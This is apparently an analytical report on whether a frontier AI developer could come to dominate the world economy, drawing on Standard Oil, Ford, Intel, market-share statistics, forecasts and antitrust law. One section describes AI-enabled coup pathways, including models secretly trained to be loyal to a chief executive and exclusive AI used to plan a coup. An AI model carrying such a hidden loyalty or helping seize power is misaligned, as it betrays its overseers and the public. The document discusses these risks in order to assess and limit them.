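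Scherer also found that the number of refining patents issued each year stopped growing while Standard was dominant, and that Standard companies received at most 12% of those issued from 1875 to 1899. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company can improve its plants without patenting anything. Standard could also buy inventions, as it did with Herman Frasch's method for removing sulfur from oil. It spent about $200,000 perfecting the method, which made the oil from its Ohio fields far more valuable. The Burton case suggests that Standard was reluctant to take a risk, since it had plenty of money and already owned the invention.

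### Ford and the Model T

Ford's advantage came mainly from a better way of making cars. In the summer of 1913, its workers needed 12.5 hours to assemble a Model T chassis. By December, with a moving assembly line, they needed 2 hours and 38 minutes (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, *The Model T*, 2025). In 1914, Ford made 20 cars per employee, while the rest of the American industry made about four.

Ford used these savings to cut prices. The Model T's price fell by about half between 1909 and 1915, and halved again by 1921 after adjusting for inflation. The court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* gives the sales and profits used to calculate the last column.

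| Financial year | Cars sold | Profit | Profit per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 18,664 | $4.5 million | $242 |
| 1912 | 68,544 | $13.1 million | $190 |
| 1914 | 248,307 | $30.3 million | $122 |
| 1916 | 472,350 | $60.0 million | $127 |

Ford's profit per car fell by almost half in six years, but its total profit rose 13-fold because it sold 25 times as many cars. By July 1916 the company had accumulated a surplus of $112 million. It needed much of this for its giant River Rouge factory, according to *Dodge v. Ford*, a paper on the lawsuit that followed. Henry Ford therefore stopped paying special dividends, and the Dodge brothers, shareholders who had started their own car company, sued him. The court ordered a large dividend but let him build the factory.

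In 1921 Ford sold about 60% of American cars and trucks, and Chevrolet, part of General Motors, sold about 4%. Alfred Sloan, who later ran General Motors, wrote of Henry Ford that "it would have been suicidal to compete with him head on" and that only the US Treasury could have covered the losses. Chevrolet took until 1926 or 1927 to roughly match Ford's unit costs, at least 13 years after Ford started its assembly line. Rivals could buy some of the same machines much earlier, but they took longer to learn how to organize a whole factory around them.

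General Motors gained on Ford before matching its costs, by selling somewhat more expensive cars with closed bodies, more comfort and frequent style changes, and by lending buyers the money. Families replacing their first car cared less about a low price than they had before. The Model T came only in black from 1914 to 1925, and an electric starter was optional until 1926. In 1927 Ford stopped making the Model T and closed its main factories for months to prepare a successor. Chevrolet took first place that year, though Ford had held a 15-to-1 advantage six years earlier.

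William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne argued in 1974 that a company devoted to making one product ever more cheaply becomes less able to introduce new products or respond to those of its rivals, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Limits of the learning curve*. They thought Ford's success at cutting costs had this effect. Ford had specialized its machines, buildings and workers for the Model T, so reinvesting in them made the car cheaper to build but more expensive to abandon.

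General Motors eventually lost its lead. Its US market share fell from 46% in 1980 to 20% in 2009, when the company went bankrupt, according to Helper and Henderson (2014).

### IBM, Intel, TSMC and Amazon

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. *Fortune* put the project's cost at $5 billion, about one and a half times IBM's revenue that year. This compatibility gave customers a strong reason to stay with IBM, because a company that outgrew its machine could move to a larger one without rewriting its software.

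IBM kept its lead in large computers, but demand moved to smaller ones. When it entered the personal computer market in 1981, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Both suppliers also sold to other computer makers, which soon produced compatible machines for less. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. As with Standard Oil and kerosene, IBM's strong position in the old product did not carry over to the new one.

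Intel used its sales of PC processors to pay for new factories, which made faster and cheaper processors, and for decades few rivals could afford to keep up. But in 2018 TSMC began large-scale production with a new manufacturing process. Intel's comparable process, delayed for years, did not reach large volumes until 2019. According to their annual accounts, Intel spent about $29 billion on factories, equipment and research in 2018, and TSMC about $13 billion. The gap in manufacturing spending was somewhat smaller, since Intel's research budget also covered chip design, which TSMC leaves to its customers. Even so, Intel fell behind while spending more, so a larger budget alone was not enough to protect its lead.

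Intel had also declined to make the processor for Apple's first iPhone. Phones then became a huge market, and most of their processors came from TSMC and other contract manufacturers. Each chip TSMC made gave it income and experience with its newest process.

TSMC makes only chips that other companies design, so Apple, Nvidia and AMD can use its factories without helping a direct competitor, and TSMC gains whichever of them does best. In 2024 it spent about $30 billion on factories and equipment, a third of its revenue. It can spread that cost over many firms' orders, and some customers pay deposits to reserve capacity. A chip designer that builds a factory for itself has to fill it with its own products.

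Amazon relied much more on investors at first. It opened its online shop in 1995, sold shares and bonds to pay for its expansion, and did not make a full-year profit until 2003. Later it used its experience of running large computer systems to build a cloud business, which became its main source of profit. Companies rarely carry their strength into such a different industry. However, Amazon now has a little under a third of the cloud market, and Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses have grown faster in recent years.

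### How long leaders usually stay first

Studies that begin with today's successful companies overstate the advantage of an early lead because they leave out early leaders that disappeared. Golder and Tellis corrected for this by searching historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Almost half of the firms that were first to sell a product had failed.

Peter Golder later tracked market leaders from 1921 onward. In any one year, 95% of leading brands kept first place, but half lost it over a period of decades, according to Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*. If every brand had faced the same 5% risk each year, half would have lost the lead within about 14 years. It took longer, probably because some leaders are much safer than others.

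Long leadership need not mean that leaders have an advantage. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, points out that chance alone can keep a company in first place for a surprisingly long time. Suppose two companies are equally good, and the gap between their market shares moves up or down at random each year. If the gap starts at *g* times its typical yearly movement, the chance that the follower has been ahead at some point within *t* years is approximately

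2 × (1 − Φ(*g* ÷ √*t*)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of three typical yearly movements, this gives:

| Years | Chance that the follower has overtaken |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 50% |

The leader has an even chance of staying ahead for 20 years without being any better than its rival.

Sutton used a more detailed version of this idea as a benchmark for 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to photocopiers, over 23 years. He chose Japan partly because mergers between leading firms were rare there. In 11 of the industries, the second-largest firm overtook the leader within 15 years, counting from the fifth year. Random movements would have produced 14.7 such cases on average, and anything from about 9 to 19 would have been unsurprising.

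Another of his tests used 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level. He split the years after that into two halves and counted the industries in which the firms changed places in the second half. If the firms were evenly matched, there should have been nine, but there were only five, a result that chance would produce about 5% of the time. In the version he published three years later, Sutton (2007) concluded that leadership lasts longer in at least some industries than chance would produce. This is some support for the idea that leads sustain themselves, but the effect is modest.

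Sutton doubts that one mechanism explains how companies gain or keep market share. Margarine makers constantly launched new varieties, but their shares hardly moved because rivals immediately copied every success. The lead in cash registers changed repeatedly as the machines went from mechanical to electronic to networked. Asahi rose from fourth to second place in the beer market with a new dry beer that its competitors were slow to answer. The top two makers of pocket calculators both raised their spending on innovation, and both took market share from the other firms. It would have been hard to predict in 1974 which industry would follow which path.

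### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is the speed of growth. Ford's production rose 16-fold in the four years to 1913, while Anthropic's revenue rose about 12-fold in one year. Such fast growth gives a follower far more room to catch up, because most of next year's sales will be new. The table shows a leader with 60 units of sales and a follower with 40. The slower growth rate in the table is close to that of American oil refining in Standard Oil's time.

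| Market growth in one year | New sales | Share of new sales the follower needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7 units | Impossible without taking the leader's existing sales |
| Threefold | 200 units | 55% |

Fast growth can also bring larger swings in market share. In the random model, if the yearly swings double in size, the leader is as likely to be overtaken in a quarter of the time, so the 20-year lead in the earlier example would have an even chance of ending within five years. Frontier AI already looks less settled than Sutton's industries. None of his 45 leaders lost first place to a firm that had entered during the period, whereas Anthropic, a minor competitor in 2023, has since passed OpenAI in revenue.

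Copying is also much faster in AI. Chevrolet needed at least 13 years to match Ford's costs, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. The first gap is in cost and the second in capability, and a model can match another on tests without being as cheap to run. But a secret method clearly protects an AI developer for less time than the assembly line protected Ford.

But entering frontier AI costs far more than entering oil refining did. In 1906 a newcomer could build a good refinery for about a third of an average industrial firm's capital. A new frontier developer needs billions of dollars of compute and has to keep spending. Cheap entry was one of the main reasons Standard Oil's lead shrank, and frontier AI largely lacks it, though several companies already have the money and chips to compete.

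Ford and Standard Oil paid for most of their growth from profits, while frontier developers have relied heavily on investors. Amazon is a better comparison on funding, because outside money supported it through years of losses before it became dominant. But many other internet companies raised money at the same time and failed, so Amazon's success is weak evidence that any particular developer with large losses will become dominant.

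Past leaders most often lost ground when customers began to want something else. The same could happen to a developer that optimizes its chips, data centers and training methods for today's language models. It might be better prepared than Ford, because much of its hardware can train and run new kinds of models. But it could still reject its own staff's invention, as Standard did with thermal cracking.

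None of these companies sold a product that could do most of the work of improving itself. Kerosene was no help in designing better refineries. IBM and Intel came closer because computers help engineers design better computers, but their rivals could buy computers too and still needed human engineers. The historical record is therefore good evidence about leads that depend on scale, factories and customers. It doesn't rule out a much more durable lead if AI takes over AI research and one developer keeps the best researcher models to itself.

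### Why none of them took over the economy

A company that dominates an industry is limited by the size of that industry. American oil output, including transport and retail sales, was worth 1.25% of net national product in 1879 and 2.58% in 1914. If Standard Oil had the same share of the whole industry as it had of refining, it accounted for about 1.2% of national product in 1879 and 1.3% in 1909. Its share of the economy hardly changed over those thirty years, even though it grew very rapidly, because its market share was falling and the rest of the economy was growing too.

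Expanding into other industries was difficult for Standard Oil. Its pipelines and refineries were no use for making steel or clothing, and it would have faced experienced, established companies in those industries. Paying shareholders two thirds of its profits made sense if it had already made its best investments in oil. The shareholders could then invest the money in other companies, including ones Standard Oil did not control.

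National borders also limited Ford's expansion. The Model T cost roughly 20% to 150% more abroad than in the United States because of tariffs and because it was hard to produce efficiently outside Detroit. This let foreign carmakers compete even when no American rival could match Ford's price.

Customers and workers also took a large part of the gains. Ford could sell 25 times as many cars only by cutting prices sharply, which saved each buyer money. In 1914 Ford raised pay to $5 a day, partly to keep workers on the assembly line and stop unions from organizing them. Growing companies also need managers who understand each new business, and they have to compete with other employers to hire them.

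Amazon has expanded into new industries more than most companies. Even so, it accounts for about 40% of US online retail but only around 6% of all US retail, because most shopping still happens in physical stores. Amazon has had to build warehouses, hire staff and win customers separately in each business it has entered.

An AI developer might escape some of these limits. The same model can write software, answer legal questions and help run a factory, so the developer does not have to start from nothing in each industry. If AI could also replace managers and workers, the developer could expand without hiring many people. But it would still need buildings, machines, raw materials and permits. And as long as several developers sold similar models, much of the gain would go to customers through competition, as it did through Ford's price cuts.

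## From the largest AI company to control of the world economy

A developer could win the whole AI market and still control very little of the world economy. Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion in October 2026 was less than 0.1% of world output. To control the economy, a company would also have to own most of the world's factories, mines and power plants, or gain power over the people and governments that do.

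### Davidson's scenario for one company

At the end of the Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson describes how a company might do it. The company automates AI research before anyone else, and its methods suddenly improve. It then uses this lead to buy the great majority of the world's AI compute. It might also lobby for favorable rules or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks. Without enough chips, the rivals can't train comparable models, and the company has a monopoly on frontier AI.

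The company would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality. But it might design a better turbine and have no factory to build it in. Its last task would be to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, before another company automates AI research and obtains a similar number of chips. If growth speeds up with size, as in Davidson's equation, a company with more than half of that capital could keep outgrowing everyone else.

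| Step | What the company needs | Where the leading developers stand |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | Clearly better AI than anyone else's | Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were level in November 2026 |
| Most AI compute | Well over half of the world's supply | OpenAI, probably the largest user, had 11% to 15% at the end of 2025 |
| Monopoly on frontier AI | No rival able to train a comparable model | At least three developers compete near the frontier |
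| Most physical capital | More than the roughly $400 trillion that others own | Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their hardware |

Just buying most of the world's compute could take years, even for a developer that grew much faster than the total supply. A company with a lead of only a few months would have to get existing chips from their owners. Google and Meta own many of these chips, and supplying them would help put their own AI labs out of business.

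### The race to build physical capital

Davidson doesn't think a company could get a majority of the world's physical capital just by buying it. The world stock is about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on such capital, would be far too little. To get a majority, the company would need machines that build more machines.

He generously assumes that it acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before its monopoly ends. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with

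$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else's $400 trillion. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double only about once a year soon after the arrival of AGI. Growing 400-fold takes 8.6 doublings, so at that pace the company would need almost nine years.

The table shows how quickly capital would have to double for other starting amounts and longer monopolies, if everyone else's capital stayed at $400 trillion.

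| Starting capital | Doublings needed | Nine-month monopoly | Two-year monopoly | Five-year monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 10.6 | 0.8 months | 2.3 months | 5.6 months |
| $1 trillion | 8.6 | 1.0 months | 2.8 months | 6.9 months |
| $10 trillion | 5.3 | 1.7 months | 4.5 months | 11.3 months |

Starting with ten times as much capital saves only 3.3 doublings, so a longer monopoly helps far more than a larger budget. Even the $1 trillion would be hard to raise, since it equals more than twelve years of revenue at Anthropic's October rate.

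Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arrives at a similar doubling time by a different method. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work. If the economy reinvested as much as possible in more machines, factories and power, it would double about once a year, or in somewhat under two years allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months, and Davidson's company would need more than 14 years.

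Binder assumes 2017 production methods and no new technology, so a very capable AI might do better. But he expects a slow start, because the world has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. The automated sector would grow quickly from almost nothing, while total production would take several years to double and electricity generation about four. A company with a nine-month monopoly would probably still be building its first robot factories when it ended.

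Davidson later added a note that makes the scenario more plausible. He had originally counted from the arrival of AGI, but now thinks the count should start after a period of very rapid software progress. By then, the company's AI would be much better at designing machines that copy themselves. The doubling time could also fall as the machines improved. If the first doubling took two months and each later one took a fifth less time than the last, nine doublings would take 8.7 months. If the first took a year, nine doublings would still take more than four years.

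The rest of the world would also be growing. Suppose the company's capital doubles every year and reaches $8 trillion after three years. If everyone else then gets equally good AI and their $400 trillion also starts to double every year, the company's capital will stay at a fiftieth of theirs. This comparison somewhat understates the company's position, because the $400 trillion includes roads and office buildings, which can't make robots. Owning a majority of the machines that build other machines might be enough to control the world economy, and that would take much less than $400 trillion.

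Even a winner could lose its lead once it approached the limits of technology and others caught up. Davidson suggests that a leading country could prevent this by claiming new resources, above all solar energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth. But other countries would have good reason to resist, so it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy. A company would face the same problem.

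Davidson concludes that a single company could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world but is unlikely to. The arithmetic supports his conclusion, because the company needs either a monopoly lasting years or machines that copy themselves about twelve times as fast as he and Binder estimate for the first automated economy.

### Power over people who depend on AI

A company could become very powerful with far less than half of the world's capital if its customers couldn't manage without it. Suppose a business replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Going back to human workers would now cost $13 million a year, including hiring and training. A monopoly supplier could raise its price to almost $13 million before the business gave up on AI. If a rival offered equally good AI for $2 million and switching cost $1 million, the supplier could charge no more than $3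 million.

Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it is part of a worst case that the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explores in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). In his scenario, governments want growth and fear falling behind China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, finance them, and help guard their secrets. With this backing, the companies can raise money cheaply and buy their suppliers and the businesses that use their models. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole" because it draws in a large part of the world economy.

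Governments could come to depend on these companies for money as well as for security. If AI displaces many workers, income tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare payments. The state would then have to rely on taxing the AI companies, which could demand a say in how the money is spent. A company could also punish its opponents by cutting off their access to AI or secretly giving them a worse version. Opponents given a worse version might find it hard to prove that anything was wrong.

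Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very harmful outcome. The risk depends on leading AI remaining expensive and hard to copy. If anyone could run AGI cheaply, a company would gain little by threatening to withhold it. He thought cheap AGI had become more likely after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown more than tenfold, so cheap and capable open models haven't stopped customers from paying for the best models. But customers can still choose between several good suppliers, which limits what any one supplier can demand.

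### When the Pentagon depended on one developer

The US military has had to end its dependence on a single AI developer. Anthropic's models were the first frontier models on the military's classified networks, but the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred it from federal contracts, as Toh and Mullins recount in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026).

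Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model," whatever the merits of the dispute. He told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other developers' models by September (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Toh and Mullins doubted in late October that the military had found an adequate replacement. Michael's figure is more recent than the reports of difficulty they cite, which date from March, but he has an interest in calling the move a success.

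The military could switch from Anthropic because other developers had models nearly as good. By the end of August, its general AI portal offered models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. If the next-best model had been two years behind, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's terms or use much worse AI.

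Even with good alternatives, the move took more than six months, which is most of the nine months in Davidson's example. A government that started looking for another supplier only after the race had begun might switch too late. Keeping two suppliers ready from the beginning would cost more but would make a threat from either of them much weaker.

In September a federal appeals court upheld the government's ban (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider and warned that the ruling threatened every defense contractor (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

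Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after it lost this customer. But a government can do more than cancel contracts. Binder notes that the United States temporarily placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A government could also order a company to close a data center and send police if the company refused. Regulators could step in much earlier, for example by blocking a company from buying most of the world's compute.

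A company that outgrew the American economy would also have to deal with other countries' armed forces. The United States has an economy more than ten times the size of Russia's, but it can't simply impose its will on Russia, because Russia has nuclear weapons. Wealth alone would not give a company that power either. A large enough lead in technology might eventually let the company defend against nuclear weapons, but nuclear states might act before it finished building the defenses.

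But governments may not want to stop a leading developer. Carvalho expects the US government to favor a few companies because competition lowers the profits that pay for research and may push developers to take more risks. He also expects it to care more about having the best model than about having many good ones, because it wants to beat China. He cites Stargate, the $500 billion data center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. With that kind of support, a company might get through the early steps of Davidson's scenario while the government still saw it as a national asset.

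### Seizing power with the help of AI

Someone could take control of a country without outproducing it. Successful coups have usually needed only a small part of the armed forces, as long as the rest did not resist. But coup leaders still needed soldiers and officials to follow their orders, and any of these people could refuse or warn others.

AI could remove much of that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A developer might secretly train its models to be loyal to its chief executive, then sell them to the army and the civil service. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military computers.

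A secret loyalty would be especially dangerous if the whole government used models from one company, because every office would have the same hidden flaw. A competing developer's models could help inspectors look for that flaw. If nearly as capable, they might also help defend against someone with exclusive access to one company's best AI. So a close second developer limits prices and also makes a coup harder.

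A developer's own staff are another obstacle. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze military intelligence, after thousands of employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, soon took over the contract, so the employees changed what Google did but couldn't stop the project. If a developer secretly tried to seize power, a few well-placed employees could do much more by exposing the attempt. This protection will weaken if AI takes over the research and the security checks, since fewer people will know what the company is doing.

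Citizens could lose influence in the same way. Binder points out that governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which gives the public some power over its rulers. A state with automated factories and weapons would need its people less. He compares it to a state funded by oil. A politician or company chief executive who took control of such a state would find it easier to keep power without public support.

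These arguments about coups are largely theoretical, because nobody has yet seized a country with AI. But they show why a company's share of world output is a poor measure of the danger, since an army could depend on a model that accounts for a tiny fraction of the economy.

### What forecasters expect

In November 2025, 70 forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from many users, put the chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy five years after AGI at 6% (*Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world*, 2024). The forecast had been 7% in December 2024 and 3% in July 2025.

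The forecast on the Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) was 10% in January 2025 and 6% around November.

| Date | One company dominates the economy | Forecasters | An AI company is a military power | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 7% (range 2% to 16%) | 54 | 10% (range 5% to 26%) | 55 |
| July 2025 | 3% (range 1% to 14%) | 58 | | |
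| November 2025 | 6% | 70 | 6% | |

The forecasts for the economy moved by only a few points, well within the range of opinion, so they don't show a trend. The groups are small, and nobody has experience with AGI to check their forecasts against. The latest figures are about a year old and came before Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue and before METR found that research at Anthropic had sped up.

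A forecast of 6% is low but far from negligible for an outcome this important. It is higher than Davidson's slower growth numbers would justify, since five yearly doublings would turn $1 trillion into $32 trillion, only 8% of what everyone else owns. A forecaster who gives 6% must therefore allow for much faster growth or for a company that dominates without owning most of the world's capital.

Someone can take every step in Davidson's scenario seriously and still consider the whole scenario unlikely. If each of the four steps had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole scenario would have a chance of about 6%. The match between this figure and the forecast is a coincidence.

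### If two or three companies dominate

The forecast for a single company leaves out a more likely kind of concentration. If OpenAI and Anthropic both keep increasing their use of compute faster than the world's supply grows, together they could end up using most of it without either defeating the other. The rest of the world could then depend on both.

Two competing companies are much less dangerous to their customers than a monopoly, because they have to keep prices down and a government that disagrees with one can turn to the other. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its rivals took the work, which is good evidence that the leading developers were not acting together in 2026, at least on military contracts.

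They might learn to cooperate, though. Suppose AI companies could earn 100 in total each year by keeping prices high. Two companies would get 50 each. If one undercut the other, it might earn almost 100 for a year, but the price war that followed would leave both with nothing. Cooperation pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*,

where *n* is the number of companies and δ is the value today of a dollar they expect to earn next year. With two companies, δ must be at least 0.5. With three it must be 0.67, and with ten it must be 0.9. A small group can therefore keep prices high more easily than a large one. Rapid progress makes this harder, because a company that expects to overtake its rival next year has less reason to share the market. Carvalho thinks collusion could be easy if governments limit the number of leading developers and exempt them from some antitrust rules.

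The companies could also compete for customers while wanting the same policies, such as lower taxes and easier permits for data centers. A government can depend on a small group of companies for decades. The American military has relied on a handful of large contractors since the defense industry consolidated after the Cold War. Toh and Mullins write that competition dwindled, costs failed to fall and the military still ran short of equipment. Those contractors have had plenty of influence over military spending, but none has come close to controlling the government.

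AI companies might gain more influence than weapons makers did because so many other industries would use their products. A government can limit its dependence on these companies without eliminating it. The Pentagon, for example, no longer relies on Anthropic alone, but it still rents its most capable AI from a few private companies. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, but Palantir owns it. Toh and Mullins want the government to keep buying commercial products while rebuilding its own expertise, especially in managing the data these systems use.

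Other countries have a harder problem. If the two or three best developers are all American, a foreign government can make them compete on price, but a single order from the US government could cut it off from all of them. Carvalho therefore wants advanced countries to develop their own AI. Those with enough chips can already run open-weight models instead, which lag the frontier by months.

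## Antitrust law, compute caps and mandatory sharing

Before governments come to depend on one developer, they can sue it for shutting out rivals, limit its compute or the pace at which its models improve, or make it share its technology. An antitrust lawsuit needs no new law, but it is poorly suited to a developer that gets ahead by earning more and spending the money well.

### Growth that antitrust law allows

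Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolize a market in the United States. A plaintiff must show that a company has monopoly power, which usually means a market share well above half, and that it gained or kept this power by excluding rivals. Courts allow a monopoly that comes from a better product, and in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court held that a lawful monopoly may charge high prices.

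Google has been on both sides of this line. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, recalls that Google first won the search market with a much better search engine, which was lawful. Two federal judges later found that it had protected its monopolies illegally. It paid Apple, Samsung and others billions of dollars a year to make Google the default search engine, including about $20 billion to Apple in 2022. It also made publishers use its advertising software if they wanted access to its ad exchange. (Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs against Google in both cases.)

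In 1945 a federal appeals court came close to treating reinvestment as a way of excluding competitors. The aluminum company Alcoa had over 90% of its market, and Judge Learned Hand ruled against it partly because it kept building new capacity before demand arrived, which left no room for newcomers. An AI developer that orders data centers years ahead does something similar.

Later decisions have been much more favorable to growing companies. DuPont had a cheaper way to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and in the 1970s it planned enough new factories to take most of the market's growth. Its share rose from about 30% to over 40%. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed the case against DuPont in 1980 because the expansion was a reasonable response to its lower costs and to expected demand. This precedent, probably the closest to the reinvestment loop, favors the leading developer.

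A leader can also outbid its rivals for chips. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill complained that a larger competitor had driven it out of business by overpaying for logs. The Supreme Court held that such bidding is illegal only if the buyer loses money on what it makes from the logs and is likely to recover the loss later. Suppose a chip earns its user $60,000. Under this rule, a developer could legally pay $50,000 for every chip on the market, even if its rivals could afford only $40,000. It would risk breaking the law if it paid $70,000 to keep chips from its rivals and expected to raise its prices after they left the market.

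European Union law also allows a company to become dominant by competing well, but it restricts dominant companies more. EU courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant, and they can treat unfairly high prices as an abuse.

| What the leading developer does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Spends its profits on compute and wins customers with a better model | Lawful | Lawful |
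| Charges very high prices | Lawful | Can be illegal if the developer is dominant |
| Outbids rivals for chips it can use profitably | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| Pays cloud companies not to serve a rival | Can be illegal if it shuts rivals out of much of the market | Can be illegal, especially if the developer is dominant |
| Buys its closest rival | The government can sue to stop it | The European Commission can block it |

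The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by letting the Commission impose duties on the largest digital platforms without first proving wrongdoing. The Commission used it to order Google to share search data with competitors. Google appealed in September 2026, arguing that the order would expose people's private searches (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). As adopted in 2022, the act covers listed services such as search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing. AI models are not on the list, so the Commission would have to treat a developer's product as one of these services or get the list changed.

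Neither system is much use against today's leaders. Anthropic and OpenAI have equally good models and Google competes with both, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that any of them has a monopoly. By the time one of them clearly had one, its lead would already be large, and the plaintiff would still have to prove misconduct.

### What antitrust authorities have done about AI

Between January 2024 and January 2025, the FTC studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. By its count, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the developers had to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services. The developers got discounted compute in return, while the investors got equity,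 a share of revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a say in decisions.

The staff were mainly concerned that a cloud company might limit compute for its partner's rivals, that a developer might find it too costly to change cloud companies, and that a cloud company might use its partner's confidential information to build competing models. The report made no finding on whether anyone had broken the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy*, an August 2025 paper from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, called the report's significance uncertain because the Trump administration had since taken over.

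The first concern now applies less to the biggest developers, since Microsoft supplies Anthropic and Amazon supplies OpenAI. It still applies to smaller developers, which have no such partner and less money to offer.

The FTC opened another investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, but it concerns possible harm to consumers, according to Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) also describes it as a response to worries about risks to people. Such an investigation could make products safer without affecting any developer's lead.

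Competition complaints about AI have mostly concerned access to customers rather than how fast a developer grows. In August 2025, xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's software. That December, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp.

### What the Google case achieved

The search case against Google is the best guide to what a successful lawsuit might achieve, because the court had to consider AI when it chose the remedy. Executives from OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity appeared at hearings Judge Amit Mehta held in 2025, Fortune (2025) reports. According to a Department of Justice filing, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop all payments for default placement.

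The December 2025 final judgment against Google applies for six years and also covers its Gemini models. According to Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, Google may not make access to one product depend on using another, and its default-search agreements must end after a year. It must also give approved competitors some data about its search index and users, and supply them with search results for five years. Competitors can't train language models on those results, and Google doesn't have to reveal its algorithms or trained models. The judgment therefore makes it easier for rivals to reach customers, but does little to help them build a better model.

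Most of these rules were due to take effect 180 days after the judgment, according to PPC Land. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to postpone the sharing. Mehta refused in May because it was too early to tell what harm the sharing would do. Nobody had yet settled the license terms, the privacy safeguards or which competitors would qualify, according to MediaPost's *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*. He left Google free to ask again (MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). In October Google was still complaining that the government wanted more than he had ordered (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

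Google wants the appeals court to reverse the whole verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The government wants stronger remedies, including an end to Google's sharing of advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

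The states that joined the case come close to attacking reinvestment. They argue that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). If the court agrees, future judges might restrict how a company spends profits it earned illegally. The argument wouldn't apply to a developer that earned its profits lawfully.

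The slowness of antitrust cases is a more serious weakness. The government filed the case in October 2020 and was still waiting for the appeal six years later. If a leader's compute grew fourfold a year and a follower's threefold, the leader would go from having 1.25 times the follower's compute to having 7 times as much in six years. The advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies* that a delay of two or three more years could let Google lock up the distribution of AI as it had locked up search.

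Courts are also reluctant to break companies up. In September 2026 another judge let Google keep its advertising businesses, so federal agencies had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Fast-changing technology can make judges even more cautious. Vaheesan writes that Mehta justified his mild remedy partly by citing the threat that AI posed to Google's search business.

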